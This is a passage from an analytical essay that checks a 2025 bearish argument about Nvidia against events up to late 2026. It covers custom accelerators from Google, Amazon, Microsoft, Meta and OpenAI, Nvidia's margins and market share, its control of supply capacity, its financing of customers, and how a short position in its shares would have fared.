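Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish TPU revenue. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported cloud revenue of $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. But he said that the vast majority of the revenue came from the ordinary cloud platform.

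In September, Kurian said that Google's TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). If he meant Amazon's chip business, which was bringing in more than $25 billion a year, Google's would be around $50 billion. But he gave no figure, and the two companies may not count the same things.

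Google has kept buying Nvidia's GPUs, mainly for cloud customers whose software runs on CUDA.

### Amazon's Trainium

The cluster of more than 400,000 chips that Emanuel mentioned was Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic around a site in Indiana. Amazon announced in October 2025 that the cluster was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, so this piece of Emanuel's evidence held up well. A Trainium2 can do about two thirds as many 16-bit calculations per second as an H100, a little better than the half that Emanuel was willing to accept. By the time of the announcement, however, Nvidia was selling the B200, which is more than three times as fast as a Trainium2.

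Emanuel also named Inferentia2, an inference chip that Amazon introduced in 2023. It seems to have been the last Inferentia chip. Amazon's Trainium took over inference despite its name, and Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, reported that Anthropic was serving its models to users on Trainium2 and Trainium3. They thought Trainium had been less suitable for research, where people constantly try new model designs and need software that can handle all of them. Amazon was making the chip work with ordinary PyTorch code, but Chen and Patel still ran into bugs and judged the software "nowhere close" to CUDA in maturity.

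Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. A year later Amazon added Trainium3SR, a chip that stores data in SRAM and handles decode while Trainium3 handles prefill. Nvidia and Cerebras had adopted much the same division of labour. Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that Amazon's own model Ergo produced 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter and without speculative decoding, 2,200 tokens per second would require reading 121 TB of parameters every second, as much as 36 H100s can read. Amazon released the system only as a limited preview, so few customers could use it yet.

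Amazon most recently put its chip revenue at an annual rate of more than $25 billion, growing by over 100% a year. Chen (2026) reported the figure from the company's second-quarter call in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) gave the same number at the end of October. The figure includes Amazon's general-purpose Graviton processors, which don't compete with GPUs, so Trainium's revenue must be smaller.

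Anthropic remains the main customer for Amazon's chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI uses Amazon's chips too. Amazon also plans to follow Google in selling its chips for use outside its own cloud, with a target of the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of the third-quarter call. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, think Amazon can make a strong case to buyers because established sellers charge large markups.

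Yet Amazon is still one of Nvidia's largest customers. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying that Amazon has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more in two years. On the third-quarter call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. Garman's figure averages a million Nvidia GPUs a year, a little under half of that. The estimate is crude because the two statements cover different periods and a new Nvidia GPU does far more work than a Trainium2. Still, it suggests that Amazon is already installing more of its own chips than Nvidia's.

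### Microsoft and Meta

Emanuel's evidence on Microsoft was that it had announced its own chips. The first, Maia 100, was announced in November 2023 and did little of Microsoft's AI work. The second, Maia 200, slipped from 2025 to 2026 after design changes and staff turnover, according to press reports. Microsoft put it into a data centre in Iowa in January 2026, for inference with OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistant. Microsoft said the chip gave 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. That figure is Microsoft's own, but it is modest enough to be believable, and it is far less than a fivefold saving.

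Microsoft said at the launch that it would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD. That autumn it also became a customer of Cerebras, another supplier of fast inference. This suggests that Microsoft was not confident Maia would meet its needs, although a shortage of Maia chips would also explain the decision.

Meta's chips, which Emanuel mentioned only in passing, were in wider use than Microsoft's. The Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) helps choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. This is a good first use for an in-house chip because Meta runs the same kind of model billions of times a day and writes all the software itself, so it doesn't have to persuade outside customers to give up CUDA.

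Meta found it harder to build chips for language models. It had dropped an early inference chip in 2022 and ordered GPUs instead. In February 2026 the press reported that it had abandoned its most advanced design for a training chip. The next month Meta announced four generations of MTIA. The first was in production for recommendations, and the later ones were meant mainly for inference with generative models. In the same few weeks, Meta agreed to buy millions of GPUs from Nvidia and a large quantity from AMD. Including Google, with its TPUs, Meta had three outside suppliers of AI chips.

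### Apple and OpenAI

Emanuel guessed that Apple must have teams working on chips for AI in data centres. Some of this was already public. Since 2024 Apple had been answering the harder Apple Intelligence requests on servers built with its own Mac chips, and in December of that year the press reported that it was designing a dedicated server chip with Broadcom, for production in 2026. But Apple was a poor example of an important customer that Nvidia might lose, because it had trained its models on Google's TPUs, and in March 2025 one analyst estimated its new orders for Nvidia systems at about $1 billion, a small sum compared with the hyperscalers' spending.

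OpenAI mattered far more. Emanuel wrote that it had announced plans for a custom chip, but at that point there had only been press reports. OpenAI formally announced its plans with Broadcom in October 2025, for 10 gigawatts of accelerators. Parekh, citing Reuters, wrote a year later that the first would be deployed by the end of 2026. By early December 2026, then, nearly two years after the essay, OpenAI's chip had yet to prove itself in large-scale use.

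OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs and advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its best models to run on them. Parekh recalls that when OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, a new agreement with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use Google's chips. A rival chip can therefore cost Nvidia money even if the customer hardly uses it, because threatening to switch helps the customer get better terms. Patel and colleagues made this point in a subtitle, writing that the more TPUs the AI companies buy, the more they save on GPUs.

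The hyperscalers had also given themselves more time to bargain. UncoverAlpha reports that on investor calls in the summer of 2026, they and Meta said they were committing to land, buildings and power years in advance but would buy the chips only months before a data centre opened. They could then choose among suppliers later, provided chips were available at such short notice.

In August 2026, though, Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote at the time that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

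## Nvidia's sales, margins and share price since the essay

Nvidia's fiscal 2026 began on 27 January 2025, the day its shares crashed, so it covers almost exactly the first year after the essay. Nvidia (2026) reported that revenue rose 65% that year to $215.9 billion, while gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. Emanuel had worried about what would happen if sales grew by 85% and the margin slipped to 70%. Gross profit would have risen by 73% in that case, but it rose by 57%.

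Nvidia's share price rose anyway. In the four weeks after the year ended, the company bought back 8 million shares for $1.5 billion, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. That is roughly $190 a share, about 30% more than the $142.62 closing price on the day Emanuel wrote the essay.

Emanuel overstated the growth investors expected. Nvidia's sales more than doubled in fiscal 2025, but few investors expected them to double again. Analysts were forecasting roughly $195 billion for fiscal 2026, or about 50% growth. Emanuel's own valuation of 20 times expected sales implies even less. At $142.62 a share, Nvidia was worth about $3.5 trillion, so expected sales would have been $175 billion, only 34% more than in fiscal 2025. If investors had expected sales to double to $261 billion, the price would have been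 about 13 times expected sales.

### Two years of results

| Period | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $130.5 billion | 114% | 75.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 65% | 71.1% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 85% | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 106% | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% | 74.8% |
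| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | $130.0 billion | 91% | 71% to 72% |

The forecast quarter has an extra week, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes, so weekly sales would rise only about 4% from the October quarter, a sharp slowdown. But Nvidia tends to forecast low. It predicted $108 billion for the October quarter and sold $115.8 billion.

If Nvidia meets the forecast, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion and its gross profit about $313 billion. Emanuel's disappointing case, with 85% growth two years running and a 70% margin, also gives a gross profit of about $313 billion. His numbers were a good guide to what Nvidia would earn but not to how investors would react. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%.

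Emanuel expected new designs to make Nvidia's links between chips less valuable, but in fiscal 2026 Nvidia's data-centre networking revenue grew by 142%, while its revenue from computing chips grew by 59%. In the quarter to April 2026, the figures were 199% and 77%, according to Nvidia (2026). Part of the difference reflects a change in packaging, because Nvidia now sells whole racks with the links built in. Even so, networking made up a growing share of what customers spent on Nvidia's data-centre products.

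### Why the margin fell

The H20 was a less powerful GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, equal to 2.1% of the year's revenue, for inventory and parts it had ordered and could no longer sell. Without the charge, the margin for fiscal 2026 would have been about 73.2%. The H20 therefore seems to explain 2.1 of the 3.9 percentage points by which the margin fell, and other causes the remaining 1.8.

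This split understates the other causes. Nvidia writes down some unsold stock every year. After allowing for written-down stock that it later sold, write-downs reduced its margin by 2.3 points in fiscal 2025 and 2.6 points in fiscal 2026, including the H20 charge. Ordinary write-downs shrank, nearly offsetting the H20 charge, so about 3.6 points of the fall came from causes other than write-downs.

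Nvidia attributes the fall in its margin to the move from Hopper systems to complete data-centre systems built around Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs. These systems contain many parts besides the GPUs, and Nvidia probably earns less on them. The margin was back at 75% by the January 2026 quarter, a recovery more typical of a difficult product launch than of a loss of customers to rivals.

The margin forecast of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027 is more interesting, because no export ban explains it. It would support Emanuel only if competitors were forcing Nvidia to cut prices, and rising costs could produce the same fall. For example, a product that costs $25 to make and sells for $100 has a margin of 75%, which drops to about 71.5% if the cost rises to $28.50 or the price falls to about $88.

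Most of the evidence points to costs. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had warned a year earlier that "input costs are on the rise", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) cited memory costs and more complex systems. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that rising costs also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. The margin will dip if costs rise before the new prices take effect, which would fit Nvidia's description of the January quarter as the low point.

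However, Nvidia expects a margin of only 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so it doesn't plan to pass on the whole increase. According to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026), a Chinese account of the November call with analysts, managers were confident about prices but did not rule out adjusting them to the competition. Rivals may already be limiting how far Nvidia can raise its prices, even if they aren't forcing it to cut them.

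Customers seem willing to pay high prices for now. Nvidia told analysts that some were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. These are the company's own figures, and they come from a shortage, when customers take whatever chips they can get. It will be clearer whether Nvidia can keep its prices up when supply catches up with demand.

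### Market share and sales

Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year on accelerators and Nvidia gets $80 billion of it. Two years later they spend $400 billion and Nvidia gets $280 billion. Nvidia's market share has fallen from 80% to 70% and its rivals' sales have grown sixfold, yet its own sales are three and a half times as large. It would have sold another $40 billion if it had kept its market share, but its accounts don't show those lost sales.

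Share of spending also overstates Nvidia's position, because its prices include a 75% margin while Google and Amazon get their own chips for much less. Computing capacity is a fairer measure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest, so custom chips were already a large part of the market. But the estimate covers chips bought over several years, so it changes slowly when buyers switch.

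Amazon's revenue from its own chips was growing by more than 100% a year in 2026, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October. Amazon was growing at roughly the same rate as Nvidia, from a much lower base, and was not obviously taking sales from it.

Nvidia now divides its data-centre revenue into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, which have their own chips and which Emanuel expected to leave. They spent $60.1 billion in the October quarter, or 56% of data-centre revenue, and 刘蕊 reported that this was 23% more than in the quarter before. Revenue from the other group, which includes smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and governments, grew more slowly, by 18% to $47.5 billion.

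Nvidia may still have lost sales to custom silicon despite that growth. Without Trainium and the TPU, Amazon and Google might have bought far more GPUs, if Nvidia could have supplied them. Nvidia's sales to the second group are also less secure than they look, because although few of these customers could design a chip, all of them can rent one from Google or Amazon.

China is the one market where Nvidia has blamed competition for lost sales. In November 2025 Kress said large orders had failed to appear because of geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market in China". Nvidia's forecasts in 2026 assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips there. The rivals were Chinese companies, which Emanuel's hardware argument left out. Export controls had done much to help them.

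### Who gets TSMC's capacity

Emanuel wrote that TSMC would make chips for anyone who paid in advance and guaranteed a volume. That is TSMC's policy, but an AI accelerator also needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In most designs, a thin layer of silicon connects the processor to its HBM, with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at full speed. TSMC does most of this packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. A newcomer with a finished design and plenty of money still has to find packaging and memory that nobody else has reserved.

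Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia had reserved about 60% of the world's advanced packaging capacity for 2026, followed by Broadcom with about 15%. By October 2026, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had reached $390 billion, which would cover nearly two years of production costs based on Nvidia's forecasts for fiscal 2028. Kerravala (2026) reported in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that some of its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

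According to its annual report, Nvidia gets this priority by placing orders it cannot cancel, paying premiums and putting down deposits, sometimes more than a year ahead. Emanuel thought these same terms would let a rival compete, but they favour whoever can promise the most money for the longest time, which in 2026 was Nvidia.

Google and Amazon still got enough capacity to build millions of accelerators, so Nvidia's bookings did not shut out its richest competitors. Cerebras avoided part of the shortage because its wafers use no HBM. Emanuel was right that TSMC would serve Nvidia's rivals, but he missed how much a shortage favours the largest buyer.

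The commitments are also a risk, because Nvidia would still owe its suppliers the money if demand fell or customers switched to their own chips in large numbers. The commitments are nearly 90 times the size of the H20 charge, which arose partly from similar commitments.

### Lending to customers

Some of Nvidia's sales depend on its own money. In fiscal 2026 it invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI companies that buy its chips directly or through a cloud provider. It spent another $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Critics object that Nvidia is partly paying itself when it funds its buyers, and that its revenue therefore overstates real demand.

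The first-half purchases equal 24% of Nvidia's revenue for the same period. The share of revenue that came straight back from those purchases as orders must be lower, because Nvidia also buys shares in suppliers and partners. Guarantees are harder to judge because they cost nothing until a customer fails to pay. By the autumn they had reached $118 billion, up from the $3.5 billion of guarantees for land, power and buildings that Nvidia gave in fiscal 2026. Nvidia has also arranged for Apollo, BlackRock and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centres over time, subject to final agreements.

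The amount customers owed Nvidia also rose, from about 45 days' worth of sales at the end of April 2026 to about 60 at the end of July. A rush of deliveries late in the quarter could explain the increase, but so could more generous payment terms.

Nvidia answered, in 刘蕊's account of the November call, that it limits its support to land, power and buildings, charges every customer the same price, and allocates chips according to whether a customer has a site ready and the money to pay. Managers also expected the leading AI labs to provide only about 15% of data-centre revenue for the year, which suggests that most sales don't depend on a few companies that lose money. But in its annual report, Nvidia warns that the startups may never become profitable and that it may earn no return on its investments in them. If a partner defaults on a lease that Nvidia has guaranteed, Nvidia may choose to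 take over the lease.

Nvidia's sales are weaker evidence against Emanuel's argument than they look, since a customer may choose GPUs over a TPU because Nvidia helped pay for the building. But Nvidia's rivals also help finance their customers, and a large example is Broadcom's $42 billion of notes for Anthropic's chip rent.

### What a short seller would have made

Someone who sold Nvidia's shares short at $142.62 at the close on 24 January 2025 and bought them back the following Monday at $118.42 would have made $24.20 a share, or 17%. Nvidia has not split its shares since then, so later prices can be compared directly with these.

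A short seller who held on until 6 November 2026 would have lost about $46 a share, or 32%, before the cost of borrowing. The shares were then trading at $188.41, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Sets Fiscal Third-Quarter Revenue Forecast at $108 Billion* (2026). The loss includes about 55 cents a share in dividends, which a short seller has to pay to the lender of the shares.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November over his personal conduct. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that by 17 November the shares had fallen more than 36% in a month. The short seller was back in profit unless the shares had stood above about $223 in mid-October. Rival chips had little to do with the fall. The October results, published on the evening of 17 November, beat analysts' forecasts, and the shares rose in late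 trading.

The chairman told investors on the same day that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reported his reinstatement on 23 November. Counting 80 cents in total dividend payments, the short position would have lost money in early December at any share price above about $141.80. Price moves in those weeks are a poor test of the essay because they coincided with Huang's departure and return.

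Emanuel soon turned his attention to CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs. TechRadar reported in 2025 that he compared it to WeWork, which took long leases on offices, rented them out for short periods and eventually went bankrupt. The comparison depends on GPU rents falling while CoreWeave's debts remain. In the autumn of 2026, according to Nvidia, rents for its GPUs were still rising.
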